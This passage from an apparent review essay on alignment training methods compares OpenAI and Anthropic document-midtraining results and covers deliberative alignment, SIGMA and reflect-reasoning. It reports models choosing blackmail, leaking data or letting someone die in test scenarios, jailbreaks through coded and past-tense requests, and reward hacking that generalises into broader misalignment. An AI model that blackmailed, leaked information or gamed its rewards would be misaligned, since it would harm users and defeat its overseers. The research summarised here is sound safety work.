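| Model | Small and medium-sized Claude models | About the size of o4-mini |
| Later training | General chat, then in some runs reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training |
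| Main comparison | No documents | No documents, or documents about badly behaved AIs |
| Blackmail | Fell from 65% to 19% | Least common with good documents |

They agree about blackmail, the clearest case in which they ran similar tests. They disagree about how much else improves, perhaps partly because their later training differed. Li and colleagues found that documents had their full effect only when examples of good behaviour followed them, and OpenAI's models received no such examples. The missing examples can't be the whole explanation, because the blackmail rate in Anthropic's tests fell even when only general chat training followed the documents.

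The content of the documents is another possible explanation. Anthropic's documents discussed principles at length, and its researchers kept revising them until they worked. OpenAI's documents described choices in particular scenarios, though they also gave the AI's reasons, and OpenAI did not try other collections. It mentions knowledge of a model's spec and demonstrations of reasoning about the spec as things to try next.

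OpenAI's experiment was better designed to test whether the documents' content matters at all. A comparison with a model trained without documents can't separate the effect of good examples from the effect of raising the subject, so raising the subject might also explain some of Anthropic's improvement. That explanation doesn't easily fit the cheese experiment, in which two sets of documents led models to two different values.

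A later OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), did find broad generalization from training on conversations instead of documents. The researchers mixed a small share of conversations that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a model given the same amount of training without those conversations. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

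Both labs have therefore found that good behaviour can spread from one kind of conversation to quite different situations. OpenAI's negative result is good evidence against relying on one particular collection of documents, but weaker evidence against midtraining in general.

### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason from written rules before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used it for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without safety data. It then gives the model the relevant safety rules along with each prompt and records its reasoning and answer. It deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers, so the model has to recall the rules itself. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a second model, which is given the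 rules, scores the answers.

In ordinary refusal training, a model has to infer the rules from examples. Here the training data states them, so the model is given Rule A and doesn't have to choose between A and B. Reasoning can also turn an unfamiliar wording into a familiar one. In OpenAI's example, the o1 model receives a request in a simple letter code, decodes it in its reasoning, compares it with the rules and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused harmless requests less often, and that the training generalized well to unfamiliar safety scenarios.

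Reasoning doesn't help if the model wrongly concludes that the rule doesn't apply. In the past-tense experiment, o1-preview and o1-mini often answered harmful requests after reasoning that the question was historical. OpenAI's published comparison is for the later o1, so these two early versions may have had different safety training.

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) tested a version of deliberative alignment on agentic tasks unlike its training data. They trained Qwen 3.6 27B on single-turn conversations, then measured how often it chose blackmail, leaking information or letting someone die in versions of Anthropic's scenarios. The average rate fell from 79.1% to 11.6% with supervised fine-tuning and to 25.1% with reinforcement learning.

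Their own method, SIGMA, reduced it to 3.8% and 9.0%. The model writes its own training tasks from a spec, in pairs that differ in one important fact, such as whether an agent has permission for an action. A model can't get both tasks right by relying on the subject or wording they share. The improvement was smaller on a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, where the harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8.

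Much of SIGMA's effect depended on the model reasoning before it acted. The table shows the average misbehaviour rate in Anthropic's scenarios with this reasoning switched on and off.

| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1% | 84.0% |
| SIGMA, supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 38.4% |
| SIGMA, reinforcement learning | 9.0% | 32.5% |

Even without reasoning, the trained models misbehaved less than half as often as the original model, so the training had also changed their default behavior. But a developer who switched reasoning off to save money would lose much of the protection.

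Older behaviour can also persist alongside the new reasoning. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small models on safety reasoning written by other models, then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Many requests whose first answer was unsafe got safe answers more than half the time. When an answer was unsafe, the trained model's activations tended to be closer to those of the original model, before this training. Choosing the answer whose activations differed most from the original model's cut attack success rates by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. The smallest of these models had half a billion weights, and none had learned from its own reasoning as OpenAI's did, so larger models may keep less of their old behaviour.

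### How far the word "structural" applies

A model could be called "structural" if it behaved well because it applied a principle, and did so equally well with any wording and in any setting. A more modest explanation for good behavior is that good datasets of this kind contain a richer set of examples, which the model extends to situations that are similar in some way.

The evidence doesn't cleanly separate the two. Rewriting the answers to the same advice prompts made a nearly twentyfold difference, so the range of prompts can't be the only thing that matters. But Zhang and colleagues found that detailed subrules worked about as well as explanations, and that a spec reduced to the titles of its principles worked less well. Li and colleagues also found that detailed subrules helped a good deal. More detail seems to help whether or not it consists of reasons.

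*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training something invariant, and it does so by varying the principles themselves. It paired each training prompt with a random selection from 125 principles. The model had to draft an answer, criticise it against those principles and revise it if necessary. Because the principles kept changing, the model could do well only by learning to read and apply whichever ones it received.

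They then tested five models on 16 principles that the training had left out. In 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, a judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of models that only had the principles in their system prompt. The improvement extended to medical and financial principles, although the training had covered neither field. These comparisons don't measure how often a model still breaks a principle, and the 16 principles came from the same pool as the 125. Still, the results are better evidence of a general skill than a low score under one fixed constitution.

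A harder test is whether a principle still governs behaviour when later training works against it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether training on documents beforehand could keep a model that learns to reward hack from becoming misaligned more broadly, as an inoculation prompt does during training. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, then rewarded the model for cheating.

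By every behavioural measure, the model had accepted the view in the documents. It expressed the view when questioned, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet learning to cheat made it more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, with average misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The inoculation prompt, by contrast, kept misalignment about as low as in models that never learned to cheat.

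Documents did steer later learning when they linked reward hacking to ethical stances the model had not previously connected with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association fairly predictably but do not easily override an old one. They used one model and one small set of coding tasks, and larger collections of documents might work better.

"Structural" is therefore too strong a word for what these methods have achieved so far. Haavelmo's idea of autonomy as a matter of degree fits better, since training on reasons has produced behaviour that holds under more changes than training on near-copies of a test. Economists' structural models also turned out to be less stable than their name implied. A model's account of its own principles can be wrong about what it will do, which gives developers another reason for caution. Interviewing Jose and Stastny's model before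 its reinforcement learning would have wrongly suggested that the documents would protect it.
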